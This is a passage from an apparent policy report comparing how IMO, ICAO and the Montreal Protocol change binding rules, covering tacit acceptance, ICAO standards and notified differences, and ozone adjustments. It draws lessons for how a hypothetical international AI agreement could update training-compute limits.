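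The group's first meeting, in September, left the framework largely intact (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). The second meeting, from 23 to 27 November, ended without an agreed text. Japan and Singapore had led informal talks, but some members objected to giving a summary of them any formal status. According to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), the UCL team found that most of the states that spoke still supported the 2025 design, but more of them than before were open to letting shipowners fund projects directly.

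Several delegations made the more basic objection that mandatory contributions fall outside Annex VI. If the other parties accepted this, the contributions would presumably need a new annex or a separate treaty, and either would require explicit acceptance.

The committee met again on 30 November. That morning IMO extended the regular session to Friday 4 December, which used up the day reserved for adoption. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), this ruled out a vote because IMO had circulated the framework for adoption at the extraordinary session, and the regular session could not adopt it.

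At a press conference that Friday, IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, gave his reason for not forcing a vote. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that Dominguez saw member states looking for a compromise that could unite them. He argued that a decision that sacrificed unity could make the later work harder, since governments still had to write guidelines, implement the rules and set up verification and certification. His concern is reasonable, because IMO has no inspectors of its own and relies on governments to enforce its rules. A narrow win over the objections of major flag states might have produced a charge that was hard to collect.

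The committee approved an outline for a new legal text instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. The outline replaces the two limits on fuel emissions with a single limit that would later split in two, but gives no date for the split and no figures. It also lets companies invest in decarbonisation projects instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Because these could be "investments with returns", a company might profit from missing its target. Tonga's delegation complained that the outline was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

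That session is due in April 2027, and Dominguez said that it would negotiate the new text and not reconsider the approved framework.

| Step | Plan in April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Next negotiation or adoption | Adoption in October 2025 | Talks in April 2027, with no fixed date for adoption |
| Entry into force | March 2027 | 2029 |
| First year in which ships must comply | 2028 | 2030 |

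The new dates leave governments some time to adopt the rules. Under tacit acceptance, they could adopt rules that must be in force by 1 January 2030 as late as the end of August 2028. If they choose explicit acceptance, there is no way to calculate the latest adoption date.

### What tacit acceptance could speed up

The October 2025 session was due to adopt the framework in a package with three uncontroversial changes to Annex VI, including stricter pollution limits for ships in a zone of the North-East Atlantic. The adjournment delayed these changes too. But the committee took the Atlantic zone out of the package and adopted it in spring 2026, about six months later than planned. IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026) gives its date of entry into force as 1 September 2027, which is 16 months after adoption, the minimum under MARPOL.

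The Atlantic zone and the framework both amend the same annex, and the same committee handled them. Tacit acceptance gave the zone a firm date as soon as governments adopted it. It has not sped up the framework, which governments have yet to adopt, because it shortens only the time after adoption. If the new rules enter into force at the start of 2029, almost 45 months will have passed since their approval in April 2025, and tacit acceptance will account for 16 of them. Even a one-month objection period would not have helped governments agree in October 2025.

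Tacit acceptance may make agreement harder to reach, because a government that dislikes an amendment cannot avoid it simply by not ratifying it, and so has more reason to fight its adoption. This probably explains some of the effort the United States put into opposing the framework in October 2025, although it objected to a global charge so strongly that it might have fought the framework under any procedure.

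### Consent or obstruction

Opponents argue that a charge this significant needs each state's explicit consent, and the framework differs from the usual contents of MARPOL. BIMCO, which wants to keep tacit acceptance, acknowledges that the framework "is not a small adjustment". It notes that several governments had doubted whether an economic measure belonged in the convention, although IMO's legal staff advised that the parties could include one. The law firm King & Spalding describes a related objection, that the framework left important rules for IMO's secretariat to define later without enough control by states. This is partly supported by LISCR's summary, which says that later guidelines would determine how to spend the money and who would decide. A government that stayed silent for ten months could therefore have been bound to a payment scheme with unfinished rules. IMO replies that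 the charge is not a carbon tax, since it depends on a ship's performance and the money goes to a dedicated fund, but shipowners would still have to pay it.

However, a state could protect its own consent without changing the procedure for everyone. MARPOL lets any party declare that an amendment will bind it only with its express approval, as the United States did for the double-hull rules. The opponents may have found this exemption too weak, because their ships would still call at the ports of states that applied the framework. Their shipowners would have avoided the charge only if the framework were stopped for all parties.

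Supporters of the framework believe a minority used procedure to block a majority. Seas At Risk (2025), an environmental group, called the October session a week of "delaying tactics from a select few". The late challenge to tacit acceptance and the American threats support this view. But more states voted for the motion to adjourn than against it, and MARPOL's two-thirds rule is designed to let a minority of more than a third prevent adoption. The threats may have produced some of the 57 votes to adjourn, though nobody can say how many.

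The supporters' account fits 2026 somewhat better, because most of the states that spoke still backed the approved design and never got to vote on it. But others besides the opponents were willing to wait. In IMarEST's comments on the December session, Tristan Smith, a UCL professor who leads its delegation on greenhouse gases, said the more ambitious negotiators seemed to think a stronger deal was worth further delay.

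MARPOL leaves the choice between tacit and explicit acceptance open until the day of adoption, so opponents could contest the procedure as well as the framework itself. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this second dispute by fixing the procedure in the treaty. They could specify that new training-compute limits take effect by tacit acceptance and that charges on developers require explicit acceptance. Governments would then settle the question once, while negotiating the treaty, though some might refuse to join on those terms.

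## ICAO standards that apply without ratification

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets rules for 193 states that take effect without ratification. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, lets a Council of elected member states adopt the rules and specifies how they take effect. A government that dislikes a new rule therefore cannot ask at the last moment that it require explicit acceptance, as the United States did at IMO in October 2025. The government can, however, keep its own national rule if it notifies ICAO of the difference.

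The rules are in 19 annexes to the convention, on subjects from pilots' licences to aircraft noise, and in six sets of procedures for air navigation. ICAO counts more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in these documents. States commit to following the standards but only to trying to follow the recommended practices.

Amending the convention itself still requires ratification. The latest amendment took almost ten years, although it was hardly controversial, since it made room for more states on the Council. In October 2016 governments signed a protocol to enlarge the Council from 36 members to 40. The protocol needed 128 ratifications and entered into force when Ecuador deposited the last of them on 12 June 2026, as ICAO announced. In November the Assembly, in which all member states sit, elected Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia to the new seats, according to allAfrica's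 *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026).

### How the Council makes a standard

Article 37 commits states to work towards uniform rules and requires ICAO to adopt international standards. Article 54 makes the Council responsible for adopting them, and Article 90 sets the vote it needs and the period in which states can disapprove.

Panels of experts from ICAO, member states and international organisations write the first draft. IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, nominates some of these experts, according to its *Making SARPs*. The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, then reviews the draft. All member states can comment, normally for at least three months, before the Council votes. Adoption requires two thirds of the Council's members, currently 27 of 40, so about one in seven member states can adopt a rule for all of them.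 According to ICAO, the process from initial proposal to adoption typically takes about two years.

ICAO next sends the adopted text to every member state. Under Article 90, the amendment becomes effective within three months, or after a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of states (97 of 193) register their disapproval first. In practice the Council sets the effective date four months after the end of the session in which it adopted the amendment, as Imibo's *ICAO Amendment Process* explains. The text becomes final on that date, but states need not follow it until a later applicability date, usually in November.

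BoltFlight's *ICAO Amendment Process*, an undated explainer on an aviation website, states that a majority has never disapproved an amendment. This is weak evidence for a claim about nearly eighty years of practice, but there is no well-known counterexample, and the claim is plausible because stopping an amendment takes 97 governments, whereas any one government can exempt itself by notifying ICAO of a difference. ICAO makes both options equally simple. Its 2025 letter on an amendment to Annex 15 came with one form for disapproving all or part of the text and another for reporting differences.

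The table shows how long several changes took after the Council's decision or, for the protocol, after signature. The dates for Annex 6, on the operation of aircraft, come from ICAO's *Amendment 38 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* (2020).

| Change | Legal instrument | Decision | Applied from | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Council | Amendment to the convention | 6 October 2016 | 12 June 2026 | 9 years 8 months |
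| Annex 6, Part II, Amendment 37 | Amendment to an annex | 6 March 2020 | 5 November 2020 | 8 months |
| Annex 6, Part II, Amendment 38 | Amendment to an annex | 19 June 2020 | 4 November 2021 | 16 months |
| Ban on lithium-ion battery cargo | Addendum to a manual | 22 February 2016 | 1 April 2016 | 39 days |
| Limits on power banks | Addendum to a manual | 27 March 2026 | 27 March 2026 | None |

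Amendment 37 followed the usual schedule. It became effective on 20 July 2020, four and a half months after adoption, and became applicable three and a half months later. Adding the typical two years of preparation brings the total to about 32 months, so ordinary ICAO standards are not quick to update.

The Council can act faster when it considers a matter urgent, because Assembly policy then lets it skip consulting states. The policy, which the United States reproduced in a 2022 working paper for ICAO, also says states should have a full three months to disapprove. Article 90 requires no further delay before an amendment applies, so an urgent amendment could take effect about three months after adoption.

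The Council came closest to this after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 7 December it adopted stricter security standards in Annex 17, which applied from 1 July 2002, less than ten months after the attacks. IMO's security code for ships and ports took effect almost 34 months after the attacks.

Another policy in the same resolution limits each annex to one amendment per calendar year, so that national regulators can keep up. The Council evidently treats this limit flexibly, since in 2020 it adopted both of the Annex 6 amendments in the table and had a third on its agenda for that autumn.

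### How far a standard binds a state

Article 38 of the 1944 text, reprinted in *Chicago Conference* (2013), lets a state depart from a standard without anyone's approval if it finds compliance impracticable or deems a different rule necessary. The state must tell ICAO how its own rule differs. After an amendment is adopted, the state has 60 days to report the difference or say what it intends to do.

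Lawyers disagree about how far this still obliges a state to comply. Some argue that a state has to do little more than notify, because it decides for itself what is necessary. Others cite Article 37, which requires states to work together towards the highest practicable degree of uniformity. They argue that a state must honestly try to comply before it notifies a difference, and that the standard binds it in full if it notifies nothing.

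ICAO's definition of a standard favours the stricter reading. The ICAO Council's 2013 paper for the Assembly, *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, quotes the definition, under which states "will conform" and must notify ICAO if compliance is impossible. But ICAO's definition can't take away a right that the treaty gives, and Article 38 allows states to notify differences on grounds well short of impossibility. A state that has notified a difference is therefore fairly safe legally, while one that neither complies nor notifies is in breach of at least Article 38.

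The European Commission avoids choosing between these readings in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2020). It treats ICAO standards as acts with legal effects, some of which may depend on the differences that states notify.

Article 12 of the Chicago Convention makes ICAO's rules of the air binding over the high seas, and no state can substitute its own.

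The Commission's proposal also shows how heavily governments use differences. In March 2020 the Council adopted 15 amendments to various annexes. The Commission listed 11 on which the EU should notify differences, and in its discussion it identified gaps on three more, which concerned noise and emissions. The remaining amendment, on aeronautical charts, did not require the EU to notify any differences.

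Most of these differences were temporary, because the EU would later update its rules to match. The new noise standards applied from 1 January 2021, for example, but the EU did not expect to apply them until 1 April 2022. Others had no end date. One amendment required some aircraft to carry a certified summary of any agreement that transfers safety oversight from one state to another. The Commission considered this a burden with no safety benefit and had no plans to change EU law to comply.

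The 60-day limit does not seem to matter much in practice. The Commission made its proposal in October 2020, about seven months after the Council adopted the amendments.

The right to differ from a standard would weaken a training-compute limit more than it weakens most aviation standards. If a council modelled on ICAO's lowered the limit, a state with a large AI developer could declare that it needed a different limit and keep the old one. An AI agreement that copied ICAO's procedure would probably have to exclude its most important limits from that right, and some states might then refuse to give a council so much power.

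### What pushes states to comply

Airlines need access to other countries, and the convention makes that access depend partly on ICAO's standards. Under Article 33, a state must recognise another state's certificates for aircraft and crew if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards, but may refuse them if the requirements are less strict. A government that notifies ICAO of a difference from a standard can therefore put foreign recognition of its airlines' and pilots' certificates at risk.

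Governments of large markets go further and check the regulators of other countries. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a foreign regulator meets ICAO standards, and if it doesn't, that country's airlines cannot add new services to the United States. Mexico's airlines were under this restriction from May 2021 to September 2023. The EU keeps a list of airlines that it bans from its airspace on safety grounds, and like the United States, it can act without a vote at ICAO.

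ICAO itself runs safety audits of how well each state supervises aviation. It publishes the results, so regulators, insurers and airlines elsewhere can see which states do badly. In the early 2020s the average state met a little over two thirds of the audit's requirements.

An AI agreement could copy the rule on certificates by letting parties refuse market access to models trained under national rules that a country has notified as different from the agreement's standards. This would put pressure on companies that want to sell abroad, but not on governments that want powerful models for their own use.

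### Unreported differences

The system relies on states reporting where they depart from the standards, and many have not done so. In 2013 the Council told the Assembly that, according to the audits, the reporting and publication of differences remained "far from satisfactory". Most states that failed in this duty had no effective procedure for identifying differences, and 52 percent of all audited states had no formal training programme for the staff involved.

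The Council's paper partly blames ICAO itself. ICAO had amended the annexes so often over the previous five years that many states could not compare each change with their own rules in time. It was also slow to publish the reports it did receive. In some cases it published them an average of 22 months after an amendment became applicable, and in the worst case after 45 months. Airlines that relied on these reports could have been using outdated information. The paper suggests that these delays may have discouraged states from reporting at all.

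States must also publish significant differences from ICAO standards in their national handbooks for pilots and airlines, and ICAO holds operators responsible for knowing them. The handbooks give airlines another place to find these differences, but only if the state has identified them.

These figures are old, and ICAO has since moved the reporting online, which should have shortened the delays. But the resolution that the United States reproduced in 2022 still notes that many states struggle to meet their duties under Articles 37 and 38 and to keep pace with frequent amendments. A high number of reported differences can therefore be a good sign. The EU's long list in 2020 came from comparing each amendment with EU law, and a state that reports nothing may not have checked for any differences.

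If parties to an AI agreement reported this poorly, a council could lower a compute limit and not know which governments had put the new limit into law. The agreement would have far fewer rules than ICAO's 12,000, which would make checking easier, but a government might have stronger reasons to hide a difference.

### Two battery rules

ICAO makes its fastest changes in a manual that is separate from the annexes. Annex 18, on dangerous goods, requires states to take the measures needed to achieve compliance with the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods by Air, which set out which goods may fly, in what packaging and in what quantity. The Council can change this manual between editions by approving an addendum. Because the manual is not an annex, Article 90 does not apply to it, so states get no period in which to disapprove a change, and the Council's ordinary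 majority is presumably enough to approve one.

In 2016, the Council used an addendum to ban cargo shipments of lithium-ion batteries on passenger aircraft. Tests had found that a fire in densely packed batteries could overwhelm an aircraft's cargo fire protection. On 27 January, the Air Navigation Commission recommended a ban, according to National Law Review's *International Civil Aviation Organization Bans Bulk Shipments of Lithium Batteries as Cargo* (2016). The Council adopted it on 22 February and made it effective on 1 April (ICAO, 2016), 65 days after the recommendation.

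The ban covered batteries shipped on their own. Airlines could still carry batteries inside equipment or packed with it, and passengers could keep their own devices. Cargo aircraft could carry lithium-ion batteries charged to no more than 30 percent of capacity.

ICAO's *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2016), the bulletin that gave states the details, is dated 16 March, about two weeks before the ban took effect. It warns that the ban might lead more shippers to hide or mislabel batteries, and asks states to step up inspections. The Council meant the ban to last only until a safe packaging standard was ready, which it expected by 2018, but the ban was still in the manual ten years after it took effect.

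The second case began in January 2025, when a fire, probably from a lithium-ion battery in an overhead compartment, destroyed an aircraft. ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel studied the problem at a meeting from 6 to 10 October 2025 and recommended new limits. The Air Navigation Commission endorsed them with some revisions, according to ICAO's *New power bank restrictions will safeguard international aviation*. On 27 March 2026 the Council approved an addendum that limits each passenger to two power banks (portable chargers) and forbids recharging them on board. The addendum applied from that day.

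The rule took effect on 27 March, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Changes to rules on the carriage of lithium cells/batteries and power banks* gives the same date for Britain. The airline association's guidance, IATA's *Changes Regarding Power Banks* (2026), is dated 31 March, and ICAO's bulletin to states, *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2026), followed on 7 April. Many airlines were therefore probably not ready on the first day, although Reuters' *UN aviation agency limits use of power banks to two per passenger* reports that the Lufthansa Group and South Korea had already introduced restrictions.

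The power bank rule came about fourteen months after the fire and five and a half months after the panel's meeting ended. The addendum removed the wait after the Council's decision, but the experts still needed time to agree on what to recommend.

An AI agreement could use the same design. An annex would require parties to enforce the compute limit in a technical schedule, and a council could then change the limit by vote. States would have consented to such changes in advance by accepting the annex. As with the battery rules, nobody would have to build anything to comply, but the burden could be far greater than leaving a third power bank at home. A developer might have spent billions of dollars preparing for a training run that the new limit forbids. Governments would probably want more control over such a schedule than they have over a manual on dangerous goods.

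### Dates that industry cannot meet

The Council has also had to postpone rules because industry was not ready. One standard, due to apply from 1 January 2021, required certain new aircraft to carry cockpit voice recorders that keep the last 25 hours of sound instead of two. During the COVID-19 pandemic airlines put off deliveries, so an aircraft equipped for delivery in 2020 might reach its buyer in 2021 with a recorder that did not meet the standard. In autumn 2020 the Council was considering an amendment to Annex 6 that would move the date to 1 January 2022.

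The European Commission, which had to secure a common EU position first, recommended supporting the delay. It argued that waiting a year for longer recordings posed no significant safety risk, because investigators use them only after an accident or incident. The Commission was also postponing the EU's own deadline.

The Council had not yet voted when the Commission made its proposal on 9 October 2020. If states then had a full three months to disapprove, the amendment could not become effective until after the original deadline had passed. In the meantime, a state that allowed deliveries with two-hour recorders would have had to notify a difference. Although the delay suited almost everyone, the Council had to use Article 90 rather than an addendum because the date was in the annex itself.

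In an August 2022 paper to the Assembly, the United States complained that some applicability dates were "not achievable from the outset, on a global scale". Thailand co-sponsored a version that went to another ICAO committee. Besides the voice recorders, the paper lists automatic tracking of aircraft in distress, electronic licences for personnel, and new performance requirements for communication and surveillance. For rules like these, manufacturers have to design equipment, regulators have to write national requirements, and somebody may have to build a shared database, and each step can hold up the next. The paper suggests that ICAO had misjudged how complex this would be, and that the pandemic made existing problems worse.

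The United States had its own reasons to complain, because it was late in requiring the voice recorders. Its regulator did not propose a 25-hour rule until late 2023. But the EU had also found the original date unrealistic.

The comparison suggests that an AI agreement should set different start dates for different obligations. A lower compute limit could apply almost at once, as the power bank rule did. A requirement to install monitoring devices on AI chips would need longer, as the voice recorders did, because someone has to design, make and fit the devices first.

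The United States asked the Assembly to order a study of the causes and suggested several remedies. ICAO could survey states and manufacturers earlier about what each new standard would require. It could also split a large standard into smaller ones with staggered dates, or issue a new rule first as a recommended practice and make it a standard once it proved workable. The last option would give industry more time, but states would have no firm duty to comply until the Council voted again.

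## The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can change these limits at their annual meeting, by vote if necessary. Such a change, which the treaty calls an adjustment, binds all parties without ratification. They cannot opt out of it, whereas a state can keep its own rule in place of a new ICAO standard by notifying ICAO of the difference.

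The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The original protocol covered eight substances that destroy ozone: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common at the time in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and three halons, common in fire extinguishers. Each party has to keep its yearly production and consumption (production plus imports minus exports) of the listed substances below a percentage of an earlier level. Most of the controls therefore consist of a percentage and a date, much as a training-compute limit would consist of a number of FLOP and a date.

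### How an adjustment passes

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the parties to base any adjustment on a scientific assessment. At least every four years, panels of experts review the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. Governments therefore usually have a recent assessment to cite, so the requirement need not delay an adjustment.

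The secretariat must send a proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties normally meet once a year, so missing this deadline may delay the decision by twelve months.

At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to agree by consensus, and they may vote only if that fails. An adjustment then needs the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed countries voting.

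The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies every party of the decision. The adjustment enters into force six months after that notice, unless the decision sets another period. No party can opt out of an adjustment. A party could withdraw from the treaty, but withdrawal takes effect only after a year, so an adjustment on the usual schedule would bind the party before it had left.

The two six-month periods add up to a year, and the depositary takes further time to send its notice. At the Quito meeting of 2018, for example, the parties adopted adjustments by 9 November, the depositary sent its notice on 21 December, and the adjustments took effect on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). The six-week gap between adoption and notice is the shortest on record. After the Copenhagen meeting of 1992, the gap was almost four months, although Article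 2(9) requires the depositary to act "forthwith".

The parties could go faster without changing the treaty, because they can replace the second six-month period with a shorter one. An adjustment could then take effect a little over six months after its proposal. The parties don't seem to have tried this, probably because chemical plants and refrigerator makers need years of warning.

### What an adjustment can change

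The parties can adjust the scope, amount and timing of cuts in the substances that the treaty already lists. These adjustments can be large, and states do not have to ratify them. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

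Under Article 2(10), the parties can add a new substance only through the amendment procedure of the protocol's parent treaty, the ozone convention of 1985, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The London meeting of June 1990 both adjusted and amended the protocol. *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's permanent office, covers only the original eight substances. The Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* adds ten more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. It also creates the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying.

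New kinds of obligation need an amendment too, even for substances already on the list. A 1997 amendment required licences for imports and exports. A 1999 amendment set the first limits on producing hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), whose consumption was already controlled under an earlier amendment.

If an AI agreement drew the same boundary, its parties could lower a training-compute limit from 10^26 to 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP by adjustment. They would need an amendment to set a first limit on the computing power companies use to run finished models, or to require export licences for AI chips. Drafters who expected to need such controls would do better to include them from the start, even with very loose limits, which the parties could later tighten by adjustment.

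### Four meetings that used both procedures

At four meetings between 1990 and 1999, the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment on the same day. The same governments agreed to both, with the same scientific evidence, so the difference in when they entered into force comes largely from the procedure. The London dates are in two British treaty papers published by HMSO, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991) and *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). For the 1997 adjustments, the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting* (1997) gives 4 June 1998 as the date of entry into force, while the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997) gives 5 June.

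| Meeting | Adopted | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 (8 months) | 10 August 1992 (25 months) | 17 |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 (10 months) | 14 June 1994 (19 months) | 9 |
| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 4 June 1998 (9 months) | 10 November 1999 (26 months) | 17 |
| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | 28 July 2000 (8 months) | 25 February 2002 (27 months) | 19 |

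The average saving is about fifteen and a half months. It would have been larger if the parties had not made their amendments unusually easy to bring into force. Each amendment named a target date and needed only 20 ratifications, although the protocol's membership passed 100 in the early 1990s. All four amendments still entered into force between five and fourteen months late.

National procedures cause much of the wait for an amendment. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, approved the London Amendment through the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991), almost eighteen months after the London meeting. It did not need to approve the adjustments, which had already been in force for nine months. The British government presented the adjustments to Parliament in May 1991, two months after they became binding on the country. This process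 is fast, but a legislator might reasonably object to receiving the adjustments only after they had taken effect.

Entry into force is also a poor measure of what an amendment achieves, because a small number of states can trigger it. In September 2007 the protocol had 191 parties. *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007), a report by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers environmental talks, lists 186 ratifications of the London Amendment by then, 178 of the Copenhagen Amendment, 157 of the Montreal Amendment and 132 of the Beijing Amendment. Almost eight years after the Beijing meeting, 59 parties had still not ratified the amendment adopted there. One of them was China, which had hosted the meeting and accepted the amendment only in May 2010, more than ten years later. The adjustments from the same meeting had applied to China since July 2000.

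Adjustments are "binding on all Parties", but a state that has never ratified the amendment that added a substance has no limit on that substance to adjust. An adjustment to such a limit therefore presumably affects only the parties that ratified the amendment. Adjustments for the original eight substances apply to every party, because each accepted the limits on them when it joined.

### The Kigali Amendment

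The parties' most recent amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), was slower. Industry adopted HFCs as replacements for the older chemicals. They do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty did not list HFCs, so the parties could not limit them by adjustment.

The Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and parties adopted it on 15 October 2016. It entered into force 26 months later, on the planned date of 1 January 2019, and had the required 20 ratifications more than a year before that. A clause let parties apply its limits before the amendment entered into force.

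The largest producers took much longer to join. The EU and Japan ratified in 2018. China accepted the amendment in 2021 (Zou and Gao, *中国超额完成《基加利修正案》阶段履约目标*, Xinhua, 2026), and India ratified in September of that year. The United States followed on 31 October 2022, just over six years after adoption. By October 2026, ten years after adoption, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified.

An adjustment would have bound all the producers in about eight months. But the delay did less harm than these dates suggest. China and India both ratified well before their first limits, which apply from 2024 and 2028 respectively. The United States ratified after the limits for developed countries began in 2019, but Congress had already passed a law in December 2020 that cut HFCs on much the same schedule. Slow ratification matters most when an obligation starts soon, as an urgent compute limit would.

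### The faster phase-out of HCFCs

HCFCs were the first widely used substitutes for CFCs. They damage ozone much less than CFCs do, and the parties always meant them to be temporary, but their use in developing countries was growing quickly in the 2000s. The parties adjusted the HCFC phase-out dates at a meeting in Montreal in September 2007.

The delegates had six proposals before them. According to *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency, four came from single countries (Mauritius, Mauritania, Micronesia and the United States), one from Argentina and Brazil, and one from Norway, Switzerland and Iceland. Under the six-month rule, the proposing countries must have filed by about mid-March. Delegates had first raised a faster phase-out about six years earlier, and developing countries had strongly opposed it.

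The United States had become one of the strongest supporters of a faster HCFC phase-out. HCFCs also warm the climate, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some delegates believed the Americans had orders to show progress on climate change outside the UN climate treaties. China, the largest producer, had been the main opponent. It told the meeting that its industry lacked alternatives and would suffer economically. Russia also expected difficulty, partly because it could get no money from the Multilateral Fund, but did not actively resist.

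Most of the bargaining took place in a closed group from Tuesday to Friday. Governments disagreed about which years to use as the baseline for developing countries' cuts. The United States wanted 2008 and 2009, while many developing countries preferred 2009 and 2010 or later, which would give countries with fast-growing use a higher baseline. They agreed on 2009 and 2010 in exchange for larger cuts.

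The new schedule is in the Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Decision XIX/6*.

| | Before 2007 | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, consumption cut by 2010 | 65 percent | 75 percent |
| Developed countries, end of consumption | 2030, with 0.5 percent left from 2020 | 2020, with 0.5 percent for servicing until 2030 |
| Developed countries, production | Frozen from 2004 | Cut by 75 percent in 2010 and 90 percent in 2015, ended in 2020 |
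| Developing countries, freeze | 2016 | 2013, at the average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Developing countries, cuts before the end date | None | 10 percent by 2015, 35 percent by 2020, 67.5 percent by 2025 |
| Developing countries, end date | 2040 | 2030, with an average of 2.5 percent a year for servicing until 2040 |

Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes this as making both end dates a decade earlier. That overstates the change for consumption in developed countries, which already had to cut it by 99.5 percent by 2020 and can still use the last 0.5 percent until 2030 to service old refrigerators and air conditioners. The industry group EFCTC noted that the change would hardly affect the EU, which had already banned the sale and use of newly made HCFCs from 2010. The main gains were in production, and in developing countries, which had previously faced only a freeze until 2040.

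According to the United Nations' *Proposition de corrections d’ajustements au protocole susmentionné* (2009), the depositary sent its notice on 14 November 2007, so the adjustment entered into force six months later, on 14 May 2008. That was about eight months after adoption and 14 months after the deadline for proposals. It was also well before the first new limit applied, in January 2010 for developed countries and January 2013 for developing countries. The 2009 document proposes corrections to the Chinese text, so China, the largest producer, had a faulty version for almost two years.

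Only 160 parties attended the meeting, so at least 31 were bound by a decision taken in their absence. Bélanger and Morin mention that some analysts worry about states with few diplomats acquiring obligations this way without consenting to them. Nobody seems to have complained much in 2007, perhaps because developing countries as a group had obtained money.

### What the money bought

In the same decision, the parties agreed that the Multilateral Fund would have "stable and sufficient" money to meet developing countries' agreed extra costs. They also told the Fund's Executive Committee to relax its rules on factories built after 1995 and on companies that had already converted from CFCs to HCFCs and would now have to convert again. Both points mattered to countries whose industries had grown recently.

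Argentina and Brazil had wanted a legal link between the funding and the cuts, but the cuts are in an annex that changes the text of the treaty, while the promise of money is only in the decision to which the annex is attached. Under the London Amendment, a developing country that cannot comply because the funding is inadequate may notify the secretariat, and the other parties cannot use the non-compliance procedure against it before their next meeting considers the case. This works as a kind of conditional escape clause, since the adjustment procedure has no opt-out.

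A year later the parties gave the Fund a budget of $490 million for 2009 to 2011, $400 million of it in new contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/10*. This was only about 4 percent more than the $470.4 million budget for the previous three years. But developing countries were due to finish phasing out CFCs by 2010, which freed money for HCFCs. Some of the Fund's supporters also had an interest in the deal because they feared that the Fund might not receive further contributions without a new task.

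### The vote that nobody has used

The parties appear never to have used the fallback vote. They adopted the 2007 and 2018 adjustments by consensus, like the earlier ones, and have tended to put off contested proposals. In 2005, for example, they deferred a European proposal to adjust developing countries' schedule for methyl bromide, a pesticide, instead of voting on it.

The voting rule has changed once. Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which favoured the United States and the European Community. The London Amendment replaced this consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. This gave developing countries a collective veto at a time when existing parties were trying to attract them to the treaty.

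The requirement for a separate majority of developing countries now adds nothing to the two-thirds requirement. The parties include roughly 148 developing and 50 developed countries, so adoption needs 132 votes if all of them vote. If half of the developing countries oppose an adjustment, it can get at most 124 votes and fails the two-thirds test anyway. The separate majority of developed countries does matter, because 25 of them can defeat an adjustment that the other 173 parties support.

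The option to vote might affect negotiations even if no vote is held, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to bargain for better terms first. China's conduct in 2007 is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that China agreed because others offered money and time. A vote could have bound China legally, but it could not have closed Chinese factories, which was what the supporters needed. Similarly, if the parties to an AI agreement imposed a compute limit on a state with large AI developers, they could bind it legally within months but would still have to persuade it to comply.

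An AI agreement might copy the 1987 voting rule but count computing capacity instead of consumption. This would probably give the United States a veto, as would a compute-based version of IMO's tonnage rule. Requiring separate majorities would give no single state a veto, which would make decisions faster in theory, but the states that matter most would probably be less willing to accept it.

### Adjustments since 2018

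The Quito adjustments of 2018, the latest in the Ozone Secretariat's official list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, slightly relaxed the controls. The 2007 schedule required developed countries to end production and consumption of HCFCs in 2020, apart from a small allowance for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners. The Quito adjustments, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*, let the parties permit further amounts for uses they agree are essential, and extend the servicing allowance to a few other purposes, such as fire-protection equipment. They took effect in June 2019, about six months before the deadline they modified.

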